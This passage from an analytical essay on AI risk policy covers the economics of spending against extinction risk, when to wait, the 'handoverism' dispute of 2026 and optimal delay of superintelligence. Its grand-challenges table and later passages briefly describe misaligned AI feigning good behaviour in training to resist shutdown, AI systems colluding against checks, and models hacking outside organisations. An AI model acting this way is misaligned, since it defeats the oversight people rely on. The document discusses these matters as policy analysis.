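Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, *δ* is the risk of extinction, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, and consumption per person was about $56,000 in 2023, so *v* is about 180. If *δ* is 1% and *η* is 0.01, which Jones treats as lower bounds, the right-hand side is 1.8%, and the person should spend just under 1.8% of their income on reducing the risk.

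Both *η* and *δ* change as spending rises, so Jones also specifies how the risk responds to an amount *x*:

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αx*)

Without spending, the risk is *δ*₀. Spending can remove a fraction *φ* of it, and *α* determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, *δ*₀ is 1%, half of that is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. As Jones put it in later slides, this would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Although this is a fairly pessimistic assumption about what money can do, the best policy in the model is still to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, because the value of life is high. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

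| Input | Baseline | Best share of GDP at a lower value | Best share of GDP at a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 1% | 8.3% (risk of 0.5%) | 23.2% (risk of 2%) |
| Part of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 5.9% (at 20%) | 20.8% (at 80%) |
| Part of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes | 50% | 7.2% (at 20%) | 12.5% (at 80%) |
| Value of a life | $10 million | 8.3% ($5 million) | 20.2% ($15 million) |
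| Years until the danger | 10 | 16.9% (5 years) | 10.2% (20 years) |

The risk and the fraction of it that money could remove affect the best level of spending only through their product. A 1% risk of which half is removable justifies the same spending as a 0.5% risk that money could remove completely, and someone who thinks doom is likely but unavoidable should spend nothing. With the other inputs at their baseline, Jones's formula implies that spending is worthwhile only if money could in principle remove more than about 0.12 percentage points of risk. A more effective remedy does not always justify a bigger budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend falls to 12.5% because less money is needed.

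The effectiveness of spending is therefore the input most worth debating, and nobody has measured how much a billion dollars reduces extinction risk. By contrast, economists have decades of evidence on how much people pay for safety, and plausible values of a life differ by a factor of about three. For the size of the risk, there are at least surveys of researchers, whose median answer Jones gives as 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question.

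Jones allowed for this by running the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including a risk anywhere from zero to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in about 33%. The average rose to 20.7% when he let the risk go as high as 10%, and to 18.4% when he kept the lower range but gave some weight to one future generation. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones picked, so the 65% is not the probability that large spending is right.

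One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Actual spending worldwide was a little over $100 million in 2024, according to an estimate from grant databases reported in DT Next's *Future-proofing*. The estimate probably misses much of what companies spend on their own staff, but the first figure is about 3,000 times the second, and no plausible correction would close that gap. It is much less clear that anyone could spend $310 billion well. The model represents the effect of spending as a smooth curve, but a real agency would need projects, researchers and some way to tell good work from bad, and Jones's slides leave open which strategies would be effective. His result supports a large increase made in steps, with a check on what each step achieves, more than it supports any particular total.

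Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach an even higher figure. They calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, even on the low estimate of risk they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. However, they compare a risky future with one in which the spending has made a good outcome certain. The figure is therefore the most that complete safety would be worth, which no available programme provides.

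Chevalier (2025), discussing Jones's paper in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest much more but doubts that his benchmarks describe how governments behave. She compares AI with asteroids, which also threaten everyone at once. She roughly estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion to halve a risk of about 2.4 in a million per year, which implies a value of only $0.75 million for each American life over ten years. Jones's method would put it at $7.5 million. Yet just 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that people may find small risks hard to judge, or may not regard extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Countries can also let others pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Jones's calculation shows what ordinary safety standards would imply if governments applied them consistently,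 but Chevalier gives good reason to expect governments not to do so.

### When waiting helps

Spending now also means deciding without information the government may soon have, a drawback that neither the table nor Jones's model includes. Economists call the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment quasi-option value. The OECD, in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis, traces the idea to two 1974 papers, one by Arrow and Fisher and one by Henry. Delay has this value only when there is uncertainty, the commitment is hard to undo, and there is a real prospect of learning something in the meantime.

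In the invented table with a 30% chance of superintelligence, preparing fully today has an expected loss of 17.6. If a reliable sign will reveal in a few years whether superintelligence is coming, the government could take only the no-regret measures now and the rest if the sign appears. That plan has an expected loss of 10.6, provided that late preparation works as well as early preparation. Waiting is therefore worth 7 units, which is the expected amount the government saves by avoiding wasted spending in the world without superintelligence.

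The proviso matters a great deal because governments cannot train inspectors, build institutions or negotiate treaties in a few weeks, and fast progress in AI would shorten the time between the sign and the danger. If late preparation achieves nothing beyond the no-regret measures, waiting has an expected loss of 22.6 and the government should have started at once. Waiting breaks even with starting at once if a late effort holds the loss to about 63, and is the worse choice if the loss would be higher.

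A government can also pay to keep the option of preparing fully later. It could start with the measures that take longest, such as training inspectors, drafting emergency laws and arranging access to measurements inside laboratories, and postpone the expensive ones until a warning sign appears. Suppose this costs 2 units and limits the loss to 50 when the remaining measures start late. The staged policy then has the lowest expected loss at any probability between about 7% and 40%, so people with very different forecasts could agree on it. If the warning sign fails to appear half the time, the range shrinks to between 13% and 23%. The policy therefore depends on reliable warning signs and on somebody having the authority to act on them.

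Sometimes a society has to act, rather than wait, to learn about a risk. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time whatever anyone decides. But some harms from AI appear only when people use it. Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that this generally favours faster adoption, because regulators then find and correct problems sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* explains that the argument is strongest when regulators can withdraw the product. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a middle course for new systems whose risks are uncertain, in which a regulator can require tests in a closed environment before deciding on release or withdrawal. A society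 can learn a lot about chatbots in schools through use and testing, but these are poor ways to learn about a system that nobody could switch off afterwards.

Uncertainty about which safety research will succeed is a weaker reason to wait than it may seem. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who must fix how a laboratory divides its computing power before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. Among the constant shares that Gan tested, choosing by minimax regret, which minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best choice, did nearly as well as choosing with full knowledge. Moving computing power from customers to safety work also did more good early on, because the knowledge gained protects against every later danger. The loss from committing early was larger when safety research also made AI more capable. Because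 Gan's inputs are judgments about risk, the result shows that the loss could be small but doesn't establish that it would be.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

Expected loss is a dangerous guide when the possible loss has no upper limit. In a story by Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a fantastic reward tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the reward until even a minute chance that he is honest seems to justify handing over the wallet. A treasury that reasoned this way would put its budget towards the largest catastrophe anyone described, however unlikely it was. It would also have to distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance. Nobody can do that for an event without precedent, yet the difference changes the expected loss a thousandfold.

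Jones's model avoids this problem by counting only people now alive, at the value that agencies already use for road and air safety, which limits the size of the loss. If the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the best spending in his model is zero. A critic must therefore argue that the risk is well under 1% or that money cannot reduce it, and both are claims about AI, not infinity. Governments also act on smaller risks. According to NASA figures cited by Chevalier, the chance of an asteroid strike that might end civilization is about one in 700,000 a year.

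The objection is stronger against a single programme. Even if there is a 2% risk of a disaster that would kill all 340 million Americans, the chance that one agency's work would prevent it may be tiny. If that chance is one in 10,000, the agency saves 680 American lives on average, and at $10 million per life its work is worth $6.8 billion. If the chance is one in a billion, the work is worth $68,000. An agency that has no evidence about which figure is closer to the truth has not justified its budget, however large the catastrophe. Neither has a programme that looks worthwhile only when its supporters count trillions of people who might live in the far future.

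### Not knowing what will help

Another objection is that although the stakes are high, no one can tell which actions make things better. The philosopher James Lenman gave the example of a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. The act seems plainly good, but she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Philosophers call this kind of ignorance cluelessness. Hilary Greaves has argued that it matters little when distant effects are equally likely to be good or bad, because they cancel out. She argues that it is a serious problem when there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects and no way to weigh them.

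It seems very hard to tell whether preparing for superintelligence would help or backfire. Safety research may speed up capability, a possibility that made commitment less worthwhile in Gan's model. Chevalier warns that if the United States accepts costly limits on AI, other countries may respond in ways that increase the risk. Nonproliferation could prevent misuse but also concentrate power. If full preparation in the invented table had a one in four chance of backfiring and raising the loss from superintelligence to 120, the break-even probability would rise from 20% to 33%. If backfiring were as likely as success, full preparation would not be worth its cost at any probability. A truly clueless government can't tell which of these cases it is in.

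If we are clueless about the long-run effects of preparing for superintelligence, we are also clueless about the effects of ignoring it, so cluelessness doesn't support deliberate disregard. Taken strictly, cluelessness would undermine every public decision, since even a new road changes who meets whom and which children are born. Most people respond by giving more weight to effects they can trace and check. A government that does so will prefer measures that do some good soon, work through few steps, and can be stopped. Compulsory reporting of AI incidents is an example, because officials can see within a year or two whether the reports are useful. Cluelessness is a good argument against ambitious schemes with long chains of cause and effect, but a much weaker one against no-regret measures and the cheap early steps of a staged policy.

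### Distraction from present harms

Critics also say that talk of superintelligence distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, faked sexual images and misinformation. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called stories about existential risk fearmongering and asked for discussion of "actual risks", according to *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, though the Lords could not rule out catastrophe. The worry is reasonable because legislatures have limited time and ministries have few experts. Technology companies may also prefer a debate about hypothetical machines to one about their products.

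Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk changes what individuals worry about. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

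The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. In the second, their rating of how much such harm would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this was just short of statistically significant after correction for the many hypotheses tested. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce the fall, and participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The paper's title is slightly stronger than these mixed results support, but the results are evidence against a strong effect on individual opinion.

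People can rate themselves as more concerned about both dangers at once, but a committee that spends an hour on superintelligence can't spend that hour on faked images. Hoes and Gilardi did not test how legislatures, regulators or foundations divide their time, money and expertise, a gap that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out. The few headlines in their experiments can't reproduce years of news coverage. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false.

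Attention to present harms may help the case for preparation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise public concern about AI more than messages about extinction do. Many no-regret measures also address present harms while preparing for superintelligence, since an inspector who can examine a model for bias has some of the skills needed to examine it for deception.

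Full preparation competes with other work, and a government should include the work it displaces in its cost. In the invented table, suppose the extra measures took officials away from work on present harms worth another 10 units, whether or not superintelligence arrived. Full preparation would then cost 20 units more than no-regret measures if superintelligence did not arrive, and save only 30 if it did. The break-even probability would double to 40%. Measuring how much work is really displaced would require records of committee hours, staff and grants from before and after a government took up the issue of superintelligence, compared with records from similar governments that did not.

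## Sorting the problems that need work now from those that can wait

If preparation takes officials away from other work, a government should start with the problems that cannot wait. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that rapid technological change would force many hard decisions on people besides how to align AI, some of them before any superintelligence could help. They reject the view, held by some people who expect superintelligence, that alignment is the only problem that cannot wait. On that view, humanity permanently loses control if developers fail at alignment, and the aligned AI solves everything else if they succeed.

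### A century of progress in ten years

The argument starts from MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate that AI research effort is growing about 600 times as fast as human research effort. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort grows 25-fold, an increase of 2,400%. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to contribute as much. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold, which together give the 25-fold growth. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, which are short pieces of text. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04.

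This comparison matters little while AI does only a small part of research. It becomes important at what MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity, when AI systems can do almost all the thinking that researchers do and contribute as much of it as humans. They thought in 2025 that parity was likely within two decades and could come much sooner. In their conservative scenario for the decade after parity, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade, even though training runs have stopped getting bigger and AI does not accelerate its own improvement. In their aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred trillion-fold over the decade.

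To turn effort into technology, they use a standard formula from growth economics:

rate of progress = *α* × *S*^0.75 ÷ *A*^2.4

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *α* is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for duplicated work, so doubling the effort raises the rate of progress by only about 68%. Dividing by *A*^2.4 accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances. For progress to become ten times as fast, effort must rise 21.5-fold. To maintain that speed for a decade, effort must then keep growing by 40% a year, which is a further 29-fold increase. A century of progress in ten years therefore requires effort to reach roughly 620 times today's level. The conservative scenario supplies far more than that, enough to produce over three hundred years of progress under the formula.

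To show what this might be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. An aircraft first crosses the Pacific nonstop in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in 1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

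A tenfold speedup in technology would not make people think, learn or negotiate ten times as fast, so they would have less time to respond to each change. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a second version, in which a century of technological change takes its usual hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions with fixed calendars would struggle too. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on Pfizer's coronavirus vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, perhaps partly because it must announce such meetings at least fifteen days ahead.

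### The bottleneck objection

Thorstad's point that a process can move no faster than its slowest essential part applies here too, because experiments take time and equipment however much thinking AI supplies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such bottlenecks but argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. Abundant thinking would also make each experiment more informative, and investors would have strong reasons to fund more laboratories and robots. About 30% of research spending goes on things other than labour. If those inputs did not grow, the initial jump in effort would have to be about 3.7 times larger. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for it to be ten times larger and round the total required up to 10,000-fold. Their table gives ten million-fold growth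 in the conservative scenario and a later passage gives ten billion-fold, but even the smaller figure is a thousand times what they need.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a more serious challenge in a footnote, which they credit to Phil Trammell. In their formula, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. But if many experiments must be done one after another, extra researchers soon run out of useful work, and the rate of progress might rise with the logarithm of effort. If the rate starts at 1.5% a year, each tenfold increase in effort adds about 2.6 percentage points. A ten-million-fold increase brings it to 19.6%, not far above the 15% needed for progress ten times as fast as today. They concede that the case is no longer clear under this assumption, especially because this version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

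The rate would also reach 19.6% only at the end of the decade. If effort grew fivefold each year, the decade would bring roughly seventy years of progress, and the aggressive scenario would bring about 130. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how progress responds to research effort at levels far beyond anything economists have observed. The number of researchers has grown about twenty-fold since 1930, and no one knows whether a formula fitted to that increase still holds when effort grows ten million-fold. But a government has reason to prepare even if progress falls well short of a century in a decade. At seventy years of progress per decade, the missile crisis would have lasted less than two days, and at thirty years per decade it would have lasted just over four days.

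The drawback of the reply about averages is that it changes which problems come first. If software advances quickly while biology and manufacturing lag, societies would face automated persuasion and surveillance long before new pathogens or mines on asteroids. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect manufacturing to catch up once robots can build robots. They calculate that a $100,000 robot doing the work of five people on $50,000 salaries would pay for itself in under six months. That assumes the robot can do the work, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

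Other economists question the premise that AI can replace researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that one such paper, by Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, mostly models AI that cannot do so. That is a fair point about what would follow if AI matched human researchers, but it gives no reason to expect that AI will. METR's finding that models could not design useful evaluations for its researchers still favours the doubters, though it describes the models of 2026 and may not hold for those of 2036.

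### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how it is handled would change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. Their scale runs from immediate, painless extinction to a civilisation of morally perfect people working together. No one can measure a thousandth of that range, so the threshold conveys how much is at stake but cannot settle borderline cases. They list ten grand challenges.

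| Grand challenge | How it could arise |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned systems behave well during training, then gain enough power to resist being shut down |
| Highly destructive technologies | Engineered pathogens, insect-sized drones and larger nuclear arsenals make mass killing easier |
| Concentration of power | A ruler with an automated army and civil service no longer needs human supporters |
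| Lock-in of values | A regime keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of one loyal model |
| AI agents and digital minds | Companies create vast numbers of AIs before anyone knows whether they are conscious or who is liable for their actions |
| Space governance | The first country or company to exploit space turns a temporary lead into a permanent one |
| Competitive pressures | Reckless countries and firms outgrow careful ones, which then copy them or lose influence |
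| Disruption of reasoning | AI argues persuasively for any claim, so people believe falsehoods or stop listening to good arguments |
| Abundance | Enormous wealth becomes possible, but a few people keep it or vested interests block it |
| Unknown unknowns | Research produces technologies and ideas that nobody has foreseen |

Several of these developments could also help. Better surveillance could expose a terrorist as well as a dissident, and AI negotiators could find agreements that human diplomats miss. These benefits make it harder to prepare by banning a technology, and in some cases the most useful preparation is to get the protective use working first.

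### A test for deferral

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that many problems can be left for superintelligence. Their reasons for starting early on the others can be arranged as a procedure:

1. Ask whether the problem will arrive before a superintelligence that people can trust. If it will, work on it now or find a way to delay it.
2. If the problem will arrive later, ask whether a chance to solve it will disappear sooner. A precedent may be about to form, a treaty may take years to negotiate, or rivals may agree only while none of them knows who will win.
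3. If there is no such deadline, ask whether the people in charge will have access to AI help and use it in time. If not, remove whatever would stop them, such as slow procurement rules or missing data.
4. If the problem passes all three checks, leave it for later.

An agreement between the United States and China to share power fails the second check. Neither country knows which will build superintelligence first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything, since the first fifth is worth far more to it than the last. Once one country has won, it no longer has that reason to share. The problem may also arise before superintelligence, because a group could use moderately capable AI to seize a government, and any later superintelligence would then belong to that group. It is difficult to make the agreement binding on the winner.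 AI systems that enforce treaties might help, but they could arrive after the chance to agree has passed.

Industry beyond the Earth is still far off, but the chance to set rules for resources in space may also pass early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. They compare space with Russia's expansion between the mid-1500s and 1900, when better weapons helped it increase its territory fifty-fold. Russia still holds much of that land. Diplomats could leave the harder questions, such as who should own the asteroids, until better advice is available, but this would require an early agreement, for example that nobody will send settlement probes beyond the Solar System without wide approval.

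Part of the question of digital minds' moral status needs work now, and part can wait. Nobody knows what makes a being conscious, and a superintelligence might make progress on that. But companies are already deciding how their AI systems talk about themselves, and their incentives differ. A firm gains from a product that seems to have feelings if it sells companionship, and from one that denies having any if it sells labour. A legislature that waits for philosophers to agree would leave those decisions to the firms. It could instead set temporary rules on how companies may treat and describe their systems, and postpone decisions that would be hard to undo, such as whether to give AIs voting rights. Under "one AI instance, one vote", most political power would go to whichever AI copied itself fastest.

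A cure for a disease is the clearest case for waiting. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, extra money spent searching for candidate drugs without it will soon look wasted. But waiting here means only that the prospect of superintelligence gives no extra reason to act now. Patients who fall ill in the meantime still benefit from ordinary research, and will need it for much longer if superintelligence is late or never comes. A health ministry could also use the third check to find cheap early work, such as collecting good medical data and making it legal for hospitals to use new tools quickly.

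### Early rules can be bad rules

Acting early also means acting with less knowledge. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that someone trying hard in 1925 to predict the next century would have missed many of its main challenges. They also give examples of early choices that have lasted. The internet still runs on protocols from its first decades, and Section 230, an American law that protects websites from liability for much of what their users post, still shapes what people find online. If diplomats wrote a detailed property law for asteroids next year, its mistakes could last just as long.

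The best reply is that having no rule also has lasting results, since whoever moves first usually keeps what they take. Early rules also differ in how many later choices they rule out. Countries can lift a ban on interstellar probes after twenty years, but nobody can recall a probe travelling at close to the speed of light. A legislature can therefore prefer rules that expire unless renewed, or that only postpone a decision.

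This works less well for sharing power. An agreement to share power has to be hard to change, because the winner will want to escape from it, so the negotiators must get more of it right the first time. Waiting is most dangerous for this problem, but an early mistake would also be hardest to correct.

### The handover dispute of 2026

If a problem is left to an aligned superintelligence, someone must still ask the question and decide whether to follow the answer. In late 2026, AI companies began arguing in public about who that would be. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he urged people to reject this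 "silent consensus", which he said had formed because people thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture as Ball's essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own.

A week earlier, Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, had described a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory. The worker did not want a benevolent AI to rule humanity, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he feared extinction more. The word "handoverism" soon spread. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, defines it as the idea that humanity will, or should, hand control of its future to AI. This combines a prediction with a recommendation, and people often confused the two in the argument that followed. The laboratory worker was predicting a handover he did not want.

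The dispute came to involve Anthropic on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited people familiar with internal discussions who said some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills contrasted this view with remarks by leaders of two rival companies, neither of whom had named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

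Mills also collected earlier statements by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei said that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, and that AI systems might one day lead research and give people orders. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in humans. An old company slide, revealed in litigation, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". But Amodei also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

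Amodei replied the same day. He called the accusation "absurd" and insisted that AI remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He does not think a faster or more efficient government would justify giving up self-determination (CIOL, *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*). He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

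The evidence that Amodei plans a handover is weak. It consists of anonymous accounts of what some employees think, a slide and remarks about particular uses of AI. The rivals also had a commercial interest in the story, which appeared a week after Anthropic's shares began trading. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who opposes a handover, found Amodei's reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements (*Being Against Handoverism*, 2026). Williams argues that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit (*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, 2026). But Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the company, has also disavowed the idea.

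Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a job is useful, but it doesn't settle every case. A self-driving car is clearly doing a job, while an AI that decides how much income each person receives is governing, even if someone presents it as an administrative tool. The distinction also does little to prevent a handover by drift, which MacAskill and Moorhouse say could result from competition. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Writing code to order is not governing, but Amodei warns that self-improving AI could advance beyond people's ability to supervise it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants governments to obtain reports on how much of this work companies have automated.

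### Rejecting a handover is not yet a plan

On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control by building it. The company also proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thought the proposal was a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

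Mowshowitz's broader criticism is that AI companies know a handover is unpopular but have no better plan. He thinks every alternative he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. The choice is difficult even if the superintelligence obeys instructions perfectly. If a single company or government gives the instructions, only a few people remain in control. If many groups have their own systems, an army that lets its AI act at once may defeat one that waits for a general's approval, so each group has a reason to delegate more. If voters keep the final say but cannot follow the reasoning behind a proposal, their approval may mean very little.

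The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed that people keep control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz praises the attempt but points out that the plan requires a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set one.

His criticism may be too pessimistic about voters. Citizens already rely on judges, surgeons and central bankers whose reasoning most of them cannot follow. This works reasonably well because other experts can check their decisions and governments can replace those who do the job badly. Something similar might be possible with superintelligence if several independent systems could check one another and people could still withdraw the systems' authority in practice. Engineers and legislators would have to build both safeguards beforehand, and neither would help much if society could no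 longer function without the systems or if they colluded.

Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that if AI will be as transformative as Amodei expects, a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build it, and no one has held such a vote. In a February interview, Amodei suggested that representative governments might help write the document that sets out Claude's values, but he would not do this yet because legislation is so slow. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's test, that slowness is a reason to begin sooner. Someone will control the first superintelligence from the day it runs, and will then have little reason to reopen the question of who should decide.

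## Deciding whether to slow development to gain time

If a problem will arrive before any trustworthy superintelligence can help with it, a society can work faster on the problem or slow the development of AI. Slowing can range from a two-week wait inside one company to an international agreement that lasts a decade. Most of the 2026 proposals are for pacing, which lets development continue. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to braking a car and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it.

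### The case against slowing

Slowing development would also delay the benefits of superintelligence. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from diseases that a superintelligence might help to cure. Bostrom replies to the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*).

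A company or country that slows down alone may also lose its lead. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei estimates that the leading American laboratories are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The lead over China may be smaller. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece hostile to Amodei's plans, reports that a model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on 4 November scored only 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. But one index of released models is weak evidence, especially when laboratories hold back stronger models.

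Anthropic has concluded that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. Neither of the two most important governments, those of the United States and China, welcomed the idea in September. President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). China's *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

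The argument that rivals would catch up is strong against a slowdown by one company, but weaker against one that binds all companies. It also depends on the leader using its lead well. A careful laboratory's six-month lead makes the technology safer only if the laboratory spends some of that time on safety.

Another difficulty, raised in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, is that society may prepare seriously only once development is under way. If so, ten extra years when nobody is worried might achieve very little. This is a good objection to early delay, but it was much weaker by late 2026. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Researchers now had misbehaving systems to study, and politicians had a reason to listen to the researchers.

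### Bostrom on the best delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which here is ordinary mortality. He takes a person-affecting stance, counting only benefits and harms to people who already exist. If someone has 40 years left to live and would live for 1,000 years if superintelligence went well, building it would give them more expected years of life than never building it, unless the risk of death were above 96%.

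Whether to build superintelligence eventually is a different question from when. Bostrom's models weigh progress in safety, which makes a later launch less dangerous, against the harm to people who cannot wait. A much simpler model, with invented numbers, shows how these inputs interact. Let *p* be the risk that a launch today would kill everyone, *r* the yearly rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and *m* the fraction of people who die each year from other causes. Another year of waiting lowers the risk by about *rp*. It costs *m*(1 − *p*), because some people die who would have benefited from a successful launch. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

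*rp* > *m*(1 − *p*), which is the same as *p* > *m*/(*m* + *r*)

| Risk today | Yearly rate at which risk falls | Yearly death rate | Risk at which to launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 1% | 33% | None |
| 20% | 10% | 1% | 9% | 8 years |
| 20% | 50% | 1% | 2% | 5 years |
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| 20% | 10% | 0.2% | 2% | 23 years |

Waiting loses more lives than it saves if safety improves very slowly, and a short delay is enough if it improves very quickly. The best delay is longer when the rate of improvement is between these extremes, and longer still if medicine can reduce the death rate without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that foreseeable progress against ageing could lengthen the best delay considerably.

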